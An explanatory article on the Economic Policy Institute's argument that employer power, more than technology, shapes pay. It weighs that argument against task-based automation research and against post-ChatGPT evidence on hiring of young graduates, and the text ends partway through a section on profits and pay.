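# The Economic Policy Institute on Generative AI, Jobs and Wages

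## What is EPI, and why does it blame employer power more than technology for low pay?

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies the pay and working conditions of low- and middle-income Americans. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, and that who gains from it will depend more on the balance of power between employers and workers than on the technology. EPI held much the same view of computers in the 1990s, and its case about AI relies heavily on that earlier argument.

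### The institute and its work on AI

A group of liberal economists and policy writers founded EPI in 1986. They included Jeff Faux, its first president, and Robert Reich, later US labor secretary. Its first money came from unions, which were then losing members and cutting their own research staffs. *The workers' think tank* (Meyerson 2024), a history that EPI published, describes a dinner at which Faux presented the plan to several union presidents, who each pledged three years of support. According to Meyerson, the unions accepted, with minor exceptions, that EPI would sometimes publish findings they disliked.

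EPI still has ties to unions, though they now supply less of its money. Annenberg Classroom's *Economic Policy Institute*, an entry on a civics-education site, says the board includes presidents of several large unions that regularly back Democrats. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Describing EPI*, unions provided about 27 percent of its funding in 2010–14 and 12 percent in 2024, while the share from foundations rose from 57 to 78 percent. These ties are a reason to read EPI's conclusions with some care, but less of a reason to distrust its data. Meyerson quotes Jason Furman, an economist who sometimes disagrees with EPI but has used its figures for 20 years, and Kevin Hassett, who chaired Donald Trump's Council of Economic Advisers and called its work "really reliable." An in-house history will naturally quote people who speak well of the organization, but these two are not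 obvious allies.

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer are the Economic Policy Institute's main authors on AI. Bivens, the chief economist, joined in 2002, and the institute lists his fields as macroeconomics, globalization, social insurance and public investment. Zipperer, a senior economist, joined in 2016 and specializes in the minimum wage and low-wage labor markets.

Before Bivens and Zipperer published their main report, other EPI staff answered a White House request for evidence in mid-2023 with *EPI comment regarding OSTP Request for Information on automated worker surveillance*. The comment covered software that tracks and manages workers and did not discuss generative AI. The main report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer 2024), came out on March 28, 2024, and set out the position that EPI still holds. In a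 May 2026 webinar, EPI described its alarm about AI and the labor market as "pretty low" (Economic Policy Institute 2026).

EPI usually uses "AI" to mean two different things. One is generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, with ChatGPT the best-known example. The other is algorithmic management, which is software that monitors, schedules, evaluates or disciplines workers, and much of it predates generative AI. An AI exposure score estimates the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks, not the number of jobs lost.

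Some economic terms also recur. Labor productivity is the output, or equivalently the income, that an average hour of work generates. Potential output is what the economy could produce if nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Aggregate demand is total spending by households, businesses and governments. Churn is the movement of workers between jobs and occupations, which can be large even when the total number of jobs stays the same. The profit share is the part of corporate income that goes to owners and lenders rather than employees.

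### Two models of the labor market

The older dispute is about why American pay became so unequal after 1979. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, calculated that inflation-adjusted annual wages grew 160 percent for the top 1 percent of earners and 26 percent for the bottom 90 percent between 1979 and 2019. (Lawrence Mishel was EPI's first research director and later its president.) Many economists explained the widening gap by skill-biased technological change, the theory that new technology increases pay inequality by raising demand for educated workers relative to others. EPI blames policy: unions shrank, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and the Federal Reserve tolerated more unemployment than it had to.

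In its full 2024 report, the Economic Policy Institute argues that the choice between these explanations depends almost entirely on which model of the labor market a researcher starts from. In a competitive market, neither employers nor workers have power over the wage. An employer who offers less than the going rate loses its workers to other firms, and supply and demand set a single wage and level of employment. In this model, graduates' pay can rise relative to everyone else's only if employers want graduates more than before or graduates have become scarcer.

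Economists can count graduates and observe the pay gap. They cannot observe demand, so they work it out from the other two. A standard version, which goes back to work by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy in 1992, looks like this:

log(graduate wage ÷ non-graduate wage) = [D − log(graduates ÷ non-graduates)] ÷ σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other, and D stands for relative demand. In practice, D is whatever number makes the two sides of the equation equal. When D rises, economists usually infer that technology caused the increase, but EPI objects that there is extremely little direct evidence for this.

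The rival model starts from the fact that changing jobs is difficult. Workers have to search for a new job, rearrange child care, change their commute, and perhaps switch health insurance and leave friends behind. The economist Alan Manning argued in 2003 that these difficulties give even an ordinary employer with many competitors nearby some power to set pay below the fully competitive level, which is known as employer power or monopsony power.

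Suppose a cashier adds $25 an hour to a shop's revenue and could earn $25 at another shop, but moving would cost the cashier the equivalent of $3 an hour. The shop can pay $22 and keep its cashier. If a union or a minimum wage forces it to pay $24, it still has no reason to cut the job. Economists call the span between $22 and $25 a "range of indeterminacy." It would explain why many studies find that large increases in the minimum wage have no significant effect on employment, which is hard to explain with the competitive model.

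A researcher who assumes a competitive labor market and sees pay diverge will look for something that shifted demand, and technology is the natural candidate. If employers can instead set pay within a range, weaker unions or a lower minimum wage can lower pay even when supply and demand don't change. Technology may still matter in this second model, because it can move the whole range, but claims about its effect need their own evidence.

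Employer power alone cannot explain the rise in inequality after 1979 either, because changing jobs was already hard in 1960, when inequality was not rising similarly. Mishel and Bivens accept this. They treat employer power as a constant of modern labor markets and argue that inequality rose as employers faced weaker checks on that power, such as unions, a meaningful minimum wage and low unemployment.

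### The college premium and the internet boom

EPI's main statistical evidence against skill-biased technological change is the college wage premium, which is how much more workers with a four-year degree earn than workers without one. EPI used the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, to estimate this premium for each year, adjusting for age, gender, race, marital status and state. The estimates are differences in log wages, which can be converted to percentages by raising e to the power of the estimate and subtracting one.

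| Year | Log difference | Graduates' pay advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.299 | 34.9% |
| 2000 | 0.488 | 62.9% |
| 2010 | 0.513 | 67.0% |
| 2023 | 0.510 | 66.5% |

Nearly all of the increase in graduates' wage premium came before 2000. If computers were steadily making graduates more valuable relative to other workers, the premium should have kept climbing as computing spread through workplaces.

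EPI also disputes the cause of the rise before 2000. Drawing on research by David Autor, Claudia Goldin and Katz, it attributes most of that rise to slower growth in the number of graduates rather than faster growth in employers' demand for them. This seems right, but it weakens the theory less than it might appear to, because technology would still be part of the explanation even if it never sped up. In the equation above, D can grow at the same pace for decades, and the premium will rise when the supply of graduates stops keeping up.

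The theory explains the years after 2000 less well. Mishel and Bivens point out that the relative supply of graduates grew more slowly in 1999–2017 than in 1979–1999, which should have made the education premium rise faster, but its growth slowed. Autor, Goldin and Katz's own figures imply that growth in relative demand for graduates fell by about 46 percent. This calculation assumes the competitive market that EPI rejects, so it is more useful as a criticism of the theory on its own terms than as a measure of technology's effect. The gap between workers at the 95th percentile of pay and those in the middle grew faster after 2000 than before, even though growth in the education premium slowed, so the premium was not the main cause of the widening.

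Productivity growth picked up sharply during the internet boom of the late 1990s, as economists would expect with an important new technology, yet the Economic Policy Institute could find no serious wave of public worry about technology and jobs from those years. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in 2000 and pay rose broadly. Mishel and Bivens calculate that two periods of falling unemployment, 1995–2000 and 2013–2019, accounted for roughly three-quarters of all wage growth for the bottom 90 percent in four decades.

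The boom is good evidence that ordinary workers' pay can rise during rapid technological change when employers have to compete for staff, but weaker evidence that technology doesn't affect relative pay. Although most people did well, the college premium in EPI's own series rose from about 58 percent in 1995 to 63 percent in 2000 (0.455 to 0.488 on a log scale).

A comparison between countries supports EPI's argument better. Among Americans aged 25 to 64 with a high school education but no degree, the share in work fell from 76.7 percent in 2000 to 70.6 percent in 2022. In Germany it rose from 70.4 to 82.7 percent, even though employers there could buy the same computers. The two countries also differ in trade and industry, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of labor policy, but they make it hard to believe that technology alone determined the outcome.

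### Automation by task

The most serious challenge to EPI's account comes from economists who stopped dividing workers into college graduates and everyone else. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines take over some tasks, the workers who used to do them have to compete for other work, and their pay falls relative to that of workers whose tasks were not automated.

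To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by gender, age, education, race and whether they were born in the country. For each group they estimated "task displacement," which is high when many of its members did routine work in industries that automated quickly. They measured automation by the fall in workers' share of an industry's income, or by the part of that fall they could tie to robots, specialized machinery and software. Then they compared displacement with each group's wage growth from 1980 to 2016. The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage growth, and displacement accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure across groups. The relationship held when they controlled for the decline of unions and for changes in market power, though EPI would expect those controls to weaken it.

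In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces can lower that person's pay while adding very little to output. Their estimates show large changes in wage inequality alongside modest productivity gains. This also undercuts an argument EPI often makes, including in *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power*, that slow productivity growth is a sign that technology's influence on the labor market has faded.

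EPI's fullest answer to automation theories dates from May 2021, before Acemoglu and Restrepo's research reached its published form, so it is not a direct reply to them. Mishel and Bivens criticized an earlier theory, related to the task-based approach, that computers were eliminating routine, middle-wage jobs while high- and low-wage jobs grew in number. They objected that this pattern was not visible after 1999, and that in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s an occupation's share of employment and its relative wage did not move together. The second objection has limited force against Acemoglu and Restrepo, who follow groups of people rather than occupations, so that a machinist who loses a factory job and ends up in a warehouse still counts in the same group.

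Mishel and Bivens also offered their own explanation. Between 1979 and 2017, productivity grew 43 percentage points more than the median worker's hourly pay and benefits. That worker earned $23.15 an hour in 2017, in 2019 dollars, and would have earned $33.10 if compensation had kept up. Mishel and Bivens estimated the effect of each policy change and added them up. They estimated that excess unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalization on terms that favored corporations explained 55 percent of the gap. A further 20 percent came from causes such as noncompete agreements, subcontracting and a weaker right to overtime pay. They assigned automation an impact of zero since 1995.

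To estimate how much unemployment reduced wages, for example, they added up how far the jobless rate had exceeded the level consistent with stable inflation over the years from 1979 to 2017, a total of 35.7 percentage points. They multiplied this by an estimate of how much each point slows wage growth. Even at the low end of the range of estimates, the loss to the median hourly wage was 12.2 percent.

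The accounting is careful, but its parts are not independent. By Mishel and Bivens's figures, 40 percent of the decline in unionization over the period happened in 1979–1984, during a deep recession, so some of the damage from unemployment may also be counted as damage from weaker unions. Some items are also not employer power in the narrow sense, since interest rates and trade agreements are government decisions. Mishel and Bivens infer the zero for automation from the absence, since the mid-1990s, of the signs that the skills theory predicts, rather than from a direct measurement of automation's effects.

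EPI's three-quarters and Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50 to 70 percent can both be roughly right because they are shares of different things. EPI's figure is a share of the gap between productivity and median pay, which includes money that went to profits and to the top 1 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo's is a share of the differences in average pay growth between groups of workers, so it explains little about chief executives' pay. They do disagree about the period since 1995, for which EPI's estimate that technology had zero effect looks too confident.

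A flat college premium does not show that technology has had no effect on pay. The premium compares average pay for graduates and non-graduates, and these averages can hide large changes within each group. Suppose software lowers the pay of bookkeepers without degrees while a shortage raises the pay of home health aides without degrees. The average for non-graduates may not change, even though automation has badly hurt the bookkeepers. The premium would also stay flat if machines displaced graduates and non-graduates to the same extent. A flat premium does rule out the simple account that EPI's opponents gave for years, in which technology keeps widening the pay gap between graduates and everyone else.

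The college wage premium is a poor guide to the effects of generative AI in particular. EPI's series stops in 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and much of what generative AI produces, including reports and computer code, is work that graduates do. If AI lowers graduates' pay, the premium will fall, and by this measure technology will seem to have made wages more equal.

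## Why does EPI expect no mass unemployment from AI?

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) concludes that policymakers can keep unemployment low however fast technology improves. If AI lets firms make the same amount with fewer people, output per hour rises, and so does the economy's potential output. This causes unemployment only if total spending falls short of the new potential, and Congress and the Federal Reserve can raise spending. The argument is separate from EPI's argument about pay, and would hold even if employers had no power over wages.

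### Productivity, spending and hours of work

As an illustration, suppose the number of workers stays the same and productivity grows 1.5 percent a year, roughly its US average between 2007 and 2019. After ten years an hour of work produces 16 percent more. Now suppose AI doubles productivity growth to 3 percent a year, so that after ten years an hour produces 34 percent more. The hours employers need depend on how much people buy, after adjusting for inflation:

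hours of work = total spending ÷ output per hour

If spending grows only 16 percent, as it would have without AI, employers need about 14 percent fewer hours than at the start (1.161 ÷ 1.344 = 0.864). If they cut jobs rather than shorten the working week, about one job in seven disappears. If spending also grows 34 percent, they need as many hours as before.

Some of the extra spending should come by itself, because the extra output is also someone's income. If the people who receive that income save most of it, the government can make up the difference with lower interest rates, tax cuts or its own spending. Bivens argues this in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, his notes for a briefing in early 2026. He calls higher productivity a necessary but not sufficient condition for a wave of AI job losses.

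The claim that AI must speed up productivity growth to harm workers follows almost from arithmetic when the harm is lost hours, but not when it is lost pay. A bookkeeper who loses a $30-an-hour job to software and finds another at $18 is still employed, and average output per hour may hardly change.

To show that recessions come from falls in spending, the Economic Policy Institute looked at the five that began between 1980 and 2007. GDP growth dropped by an average of 4.6 percentage points as they hit. Growth in potential output slowed by only 0.4 points, whereas a burst of labor-saving technology would have sped it up. This test is weaker than it looks, because the official estimates of potential output are smooth by design and would hardly show a sudden jump. But the histories of particular recessions fit EPI's account. Households cut their spending when house prices fell after 2006, and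 customers stayed home in 2020.

EPI's best example of policy working is the recovery from the pandemic. Unemployment was 6.7 percent in December 2020. Congress passed relief packages that month and the following March, and by the end of 2021 the rate was below 4 percent. Inflation also rose steeply, and economists still argue about how much of it the relief caused. By contrast, Bivens blames cuts in public spending for the slow recovery of the 2010s. EPI's own account of the past, including the excess unemployment that it blames for weak pay since 1979, suggests that governments can keep unemployment low but often don't. Its forecast about AI depends on governments doing so more reliably.

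### The record since the 1940s

The main historical evidence in the March 2024 report covers 12 US business cycles since 1948, the last of them unfinished. Cycles with faster productivity growth had lower average unemployment. In the cycle that began in 1948, productivity grew 4.1 percent a year and unemployment averaged 4.2 percent; in the one that began in 1973, the figures were 1.2 and 6.7 percent. EPI found no systematic relationship between productivity growth and the change in unemployment from one peak to the next.

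Twelve cases are a small sample, and the correlation in EPI's figures, about −0.69 where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, weakens to −0.58 without the 1948 cycle. Unemployment could also be affecting productivity growth, rather than the reverse. EPI accepts in a footnote that long periods of weak spending can slow productivity growth, because businesses invest less in saving labor when plenty of workers are available. The record is therefore good evidence that fast productivity growth and low unemployment can go together, but it cannot show that they will.

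EPI checked whether technology had increased churn by measuring how much each of 250 occupations' share of employment changed over a decade. It added up the changes regardless of sign, then halved the total to avoid counting each move twice. The result was 13.4 percent in the 1940s and 13.2 percent in the 1970s, but only 6.3 percent in the 2000s. For 2010–15 it was 6.1 percent, after EPI doubled the five-year figure to make it comparable with the ten-year ones.

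Computers and the internet evidently did not make Americans change occupations faster. Between 1940 and 1980, the labor market also absorbed occupational churn at twice the recent rate, so a large increase from AI would have precedents. But the data end seven years before ChatGPT's release, and the same amount of occupational change is harder to bear over two years than over ten.

EPI relies on Autor and Salomons's *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018) for evidence on where displaced jobs go. The paper covers 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Autor and Salomons measured technological progress as growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that additional labor and capital do not explain. For each industry in a country, they used the same industry's productivity growth in the other countries, so that they would not mistake a local boom for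 better technology. They then estimated how productivity growth affected employment and labor's share of income, the part of the value an industry produces that goes to its workers.

| Where the effect occurs | Employment | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry itself | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| In industries that supply it | +0.05 | −0.06 |
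| Through higher incomes and spending | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Through shifts in the size of industries | (not estimated) | −0.05 |
| Net effect | +0.48 | −0.27 |

The figures are average changes per year in log points, which are close to percentages. Productivity growth reduced an industry's employment by about 8 percent over the 37 years, but cheaper goods and higher incomes created more jobs elsewhere. The Economic Policy Institute draws a rule of thumb from this, which it describes as very rough: a 1 percent productivity gain cuts employment in its own sector by about 0.1 percent, extra spending elsewhere restores almost as much, and lower prices for business customers add nearly 0.2 percent. The gain from lower prices depends on competition, because an AI company with few competitors could keep more of the savings as profit.

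EPI's report leaves out Autor and Salomons's findings on labor's share of income. They estimate that productivity growth reduced that share by about 10 percent over the period, or 6 percentage points from a starting level of about 67 percent, and that nothing elsewhere in the economy offset the loss. Pay can still rise when workers get a smaller share of a larger income, but the decline in their share is hard to reconcile with EPI's claim that technology by itself is largely neutral in how it distributes growth.

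EPI could fairly answer that technology doesn't explain the timing. Labor's share fell fastest in the 2000s, when productivity growth was slowing, and Autor and Salomons's main model cannot account for this. In a summary of the paper, *Is automation labor-displacing?* (2018), they report that technology did not reduce labor's share in the 1970s but increasingly did so later, largely because wages responded less to productivity gains. They infer that technology had become less helpful to workers, though weaker unions could have produced the same pattern. Their measure also combines every kind of technological progress, so it cannot show whether AI will have the same effects as earlier technology.

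### How large could the shock be?

In the 2026 notes, Bivens compares two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.15 percentage points. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points, or about 1 point after subtracting the contribution of other technologies that AI would crowd out. Bivens points out that US productivity growth also sped up by about 1.5 points in the mid- to late 1990s, when workers did well. It slowed by about 1.7 points in the 1970s, when they did not.

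This comparison slightly understates how large a change a sustained gain of 1.5 points would be. Averaged over whole business cycles, as in the 2024 report, productivity growth rose by only 0.7 points between the 1980s and the 1990s. Still, adding 1.5 points to the 2007–19 average gives about 3 percent, close to the rate of the 1960s, when unemployment averaged less than 5 percent.

A larger problem is that both forecasts depend on an assumed limit to how much work AI can take over. Goldman published its estimate in 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Someone who expects AI to do most jobs within a decade would reject both forecasts, so comparing them with the 1990s cannot settle the disagreement.

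A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), at least asked about that possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and elsewhere surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. That is faster than standard forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but well within historical experience.

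The survey also asked respondents to suppose that AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a writer on technology, reports the economists' predictions for that scenario.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
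| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Unemployment of 6 percent would be unpleasant but not unusual, since the US average for 2007–19 was higher. The economists therefore seem to agree with EPI that even very capable AI would not cause mass unemployment. The fall in participation is more worrying, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Together, the figures imply that the share of adults with a job would drop from about 60 percent to 52 percent by 2050. An aging population would explain part of that drop, but EPI could miss the rest by focusing on the unemployment rate.

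### If AI can do the new jobs too

Extra spending creates jobs only if people do the extra work. When software made offices more productive, households could spend their gains on restaurant meals or home care, which software couldn't provide. If AI and robots could provide those more cheaply than people can, much of the new spending would pay for machines and computing power.

Economists have modeled versions of this for some time, and Autor and Salomons review several of the models. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task models, innovation automates some tasks and creates new ones for people, but nothing guarantees that the new tasks will keep pace with automation. Daniel Susskind's 2017 model has no such new tasks, so machines gradually take over all work and impoverish workers. In models by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, and by Andrew Berg and colleagues, skilled workers and owners gain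 at first, but people who cannot invest in capital or education end up poorer.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, automation moves from simpler tasks to more complex ones. Wages can keep rising if enough harder tasks always remain for people, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment, because too many workers compete to use too little capital.

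In most of these models, workers are hurt through lower wages rather than unemployment, so EPI could be right about the number of jobs while workers still did badly. Suppose a machine could replace the cashier from the earlier example, who adds $25 an hour to a shop's revenue, for $15 an hour. The shop would then pay a person no more than $15. A union or minimum wage could still stop it from paying $12. But if the minimum wage were $17, the shop would replace the cashier with the machine, and higher spending would mostly increase the use of machines.

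AI may also eliminate old jobs before people can move into new ones, even if they eventually do. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) warned that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without an increase in slack, the spare capacity that extra spending could put to use without raising inflation. For instance, programmers who lose their jobs cannot quickly become nurses, so more spending on health care might raise nurses' pay and medical prices while the programmers stayed out of work. The Fed would then have to choose between unemployment and inflation. Cook thinks education and workforce policy might suit the problem better than monetary policy.

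Cook was describing a possibility, and expects AI to be beneficial in the end. But it is probably the most serious objection to EPI's reasoning, apart from the possibility of machines that can do everything. EPI treats potential output as both what the economy can produce with nearly everyone at work and what it can produce without inflation speeding up. If AI leaves many people with the wrong skills, the second level can fall below the first, and more spending can then speed up inflation while unemployment is still high. EPI's churn figures are somewhat reassuring because they show that the economy once moved workers between occupations much faster than it does now.

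EPI accepts that it could be wrong. On whether AI might finally be the technology that harms most workers, it wrote in 2024: "It's possible. But there's no evidence of it doing that yet." In its May 2026 webinar, EPI considered what should happen if AI did cause unprecedented job losses and make labor much less valuable. It said that the owners of AI, and of businesses that AI made more productive, would gain while everyone else lost, and concluded that "Ownership has to be redistributed."

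That follows from the models, but it differs greatly from EPI's usual program. Unions and low unemployment raise pay because employers need workers, and in this scenario they would need far fewer. Waiting for proof is also risky, because by then workers would have lost most of their bargaining power and would have to win a share of ownership through politics alone. EPI's webinar notes contain no proposal for carrying out the redistribution.

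### If the AI boom ends

In the near term, Bivens is more worried that AI will disappoint investors. High share prices encourage households to spend, and technology companies are spending heavily on data centers, equipment and research, but both boosts to spending could stop quickly.

In the Economic Policy Institute notes, Bivens put US share prices at about 40 times company earnings, higher than in 1929 and second only to the bubble of 2000. If falling share prices alone brought the ratio down to 30, a little above its 1989–2019 average, households would lose a quarter of their $40 trillion in stock, or $10 trillion. Households typically cut spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. A 50 percent fall in share prices would double the drop in consumption.

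Investment has a somewhat smaller effect. The kinds of investment that include AI projects contributed 0.76 percentage points to GDP growth in the first half of 2025, compared with about 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. Bivens attributes the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI, although a third or more of the equipment may be imported, and imports add nothing to US output. In his slides for the briefing, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, he adds the two effects to get about 1 percent of GDP. He calls the loss of that support "halfway to recession" because the economy can sustain growth of a little under 2 percent.

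Bivens expected a crash to cause a milder downturn than in 2008. The loss of wealth would be about half as large relative to the economy, and each dollar lost in share prices reduces spending by at most half as much as a dollar lost in house prices. Technology companies were also paying for most of their investment out of profits, so a crash would be less likely to set off a chain of defaults, though he had seen reports that their borrowing was growing.

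EPI has become more pessimistic during 2026. In the early slides, the answer to whether AI spending was all that stood between the United States and recession was "Not really." In a later EPI post, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens put AI spending's contribution to growth at over a percentage point, and in May EPI credited it with about half of the growth in 2025. In November, EPI wrote in *The next recession*, an announcement for another webinar, that the economy was running on "just one engine," AI spending, and that a recession could arrive quickly if that spending faltered. In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, published in *Fortune* that month, Pringle (2026) reported that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics was also warning of a "deep and painful" recession.

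Such a slump would be caused by a shortage of spending, and it could happen even if AI made workers much more productive, because a technology can be useful without being profitable. EPI recommends the usual remedies: the Fed should cut interest rates, and Congress should send money to low- and middle-income families. Rate cuts might not be enough. Krugman (2026), in *The Crisis Next Time*, is especially concerned that a collapse in AI investment could lead to a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are already near zero and the Fed has little room to cut them further. Congress would then have to do more, but its 2025 tax and spending law cut Medicaid and food stamps, which help families through recessions.

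## Do the data since ChatGPT bear EPI out?

The data so far support EPI on the number of jobs, but less so on pay. Four years after ChatGPT's release, US unemployment is 4 percent, and most studies find that generative AI has had little or no effect on total employment. But some economists have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs AI could do, and that pay in those jobs has fallen behind pay elsewhere.

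In its May 2026 webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) distinguished between a fall in the total number of jobs, faster churn between occupations, and big pay cuts for displaced workers. It was not very worried about the total number of jobs. It said it was always worried about churn, because the United States does less than other rich countries for people whose jobs disappear.

### What an exposure score measures

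Economists rarely know which employers use AI, or for what, so most start with an exposure score. Researchers build one by listing the tasks in each occupation and judging which ones AI could do or assist with. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses an index that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It gives the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper's job consists of ten tasks and AI could help with six, the score is 0.6.

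The index counts a task that AI speeds up the same way as one it takes over, so a high score does not mean the job will disappear. A law firm whose software drafts letters in half the time might employ fewer lawyers, or it might charge less and write more letters. The score also doesn't show whether any employer has bought the software. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so the older scores probably understate what it can do now, though they may still rank occupations in roughly the right order.

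EPI uses a composite score from the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. The score is a weighted average of several indexes. A score of zero is the average across occupations, with each occupation counted equally.

| Group | Mean exposure |
|---|---|
| All workers | 0.23 |
| All college graduates | 1.07 |
| College graduates aged 22 to 27 | 1.00 |
| Young workers without a four-year degree | −0.61 |

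### Young graduates and the slump in hiring

These averages come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, a series of three posts that Elise Gould and Joe Fast published in May 2026. They used the Current Population Survey and defined young graduates as people aged 22 to 27 whose highest degree is a four-year degree. To make the samples larger, they averaged 12 months of data, so "2026" in their figures usually means April 2025 to March 2026.

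Gould and Fast reasoned that if AI were causing the weak job market, it should have hurt young graduates more than young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. But unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years, and their employment rates followed similar trends. They concluded that AI was probably not driving the weakness.

EPI blames a general slump in hiring instead. The second post in its *Class of 2026* series draws on the government's survey of job turnover. The hires rate, which is monthly hires as a percentage of employment, fell by 0.8 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, to a level last seen in 2013 and 2014. The rate of people leaving their jobs fell by 0.6 points, largely because fewer are quitting. That is fine for people who like their jobs, but it leaves fewer openings for people looking for their first.

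The information sector, which includes software publishing, lost 8.5 percent of its jobs between 2023 and 2026, but it employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. If those graduates lost jobs at the sector's overall rate, the loss would equal about 0.2 percent of all young graduates' jobs. Unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. The sector's cuts can therefore explain only a small part of the rise. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, though, because companies in every industry employ accountants, marketers and programmers.

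EPI's comparison of graduates with non-graduates would isolate the effect of AI only if everything else had hit both groups equally hard. But according to EPI's own figures, hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, where young people without degrees are more than twice as likely to work as young graduates, and less than average in the industries that employ more graduates. Other things equal, unemployment should therefore have risen more among non-graduates. Suppose the hiring slump added 1.5 points to the non-graduates' unemployment rate and 1 point to the graduates' rate, while AI added another half a point for graduates alone. Both rates would rise by 1.5 points, and EPI's test would show no effect of AI.

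Something other than AI could also account for that half a point. Gould and Fast report that a growing share of young graduates are looking for work, which can raise their unemployment rate even if employers cut no jobs. The two groups also compete for jobs. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst may take a restaurant job, and the person who would otherwise have had it may end up unemployed. The New York Fed's figures show only a slight rise over three years in the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree, so this probably hasn't happened on a large scale.

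The occupational data in the series are too broad to settle the matter. The four occupational groups that have added the most jobs since 2023 employ 85 percent of young graduates. But one of them, "professional and related occupations," includes both nurses and programmers, so growth in nursing could hide a decline in programming.

### Comparisons within occupations and firms

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used more detailed data, payroll records from ADP. They compared young workers with older ones in the same occupations and with workers in less exposed occupations. Employment of the youngest workers in exposed occupations fell relative to both, especially where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. In the August 2025 version, the relative decline was 13 percent for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after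 controlling for shocks to each firm.

Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Dallas Fed in January 2026, found that employment in exposed occupations declined because firms hired fewer people, not because they laid off more. This complicates EPI's argument, which treats weak hiring and AI as competing explanations. If firms mostly respond to AI by leaving entry-level positions unfilled, its effect will look much like an ordinary hiring slump. EPI can reply that hiring has also fallen in industries where generative AI has little to offer. That is a good reason to think most of the slump has other causes, though AI may still explain part of it.

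The Yale Budget Lab's findings are closer to EPI's view. It found that the mix of occupations had been changing only slightly faster than before, and that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had not declined. It also found no sign that young graduates' occupations were diverging from those of older graduates, which is harder to reconcile with the payroll study. But a loss confined to young workers would barely change the overall mix. If workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent drop would be about a quarter of 1 percent of all jobs.

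Such a loss would also be hard to detect in EPI's own data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the household survey has a much smaller sample than the payroll records, which makes it hard to divide narrow age groups by exposure to AI.

The payroll study has a problem with timing. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) also found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. Comparing workers within the same firm partly solves this problem, since higher rates affect the whole firm, but a company that needs to save money may stop recruiting junior analysts long before it cuts anyone else.

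AI has probably reduced hiring of the youngest workers in some occupations, by too little to change the national totals. EPI is right that nobody has shown more than that. But similar increases in unemployment among graduates and non-graduates are weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

### Profits and pay

If AI were allowing firms to replace workers and hold down wages, the profit share should be rising. Bivens reports in his Economic Policy Institute briefing notes from early 2026 that it has been falling. Among corporations outside finance, the share rose by about 5 percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, when supply problems gave firms unusual power to raise prices. Workers then regained 2 of those points during 2024 and 2025, when companies were supposedly adopting AI faster.

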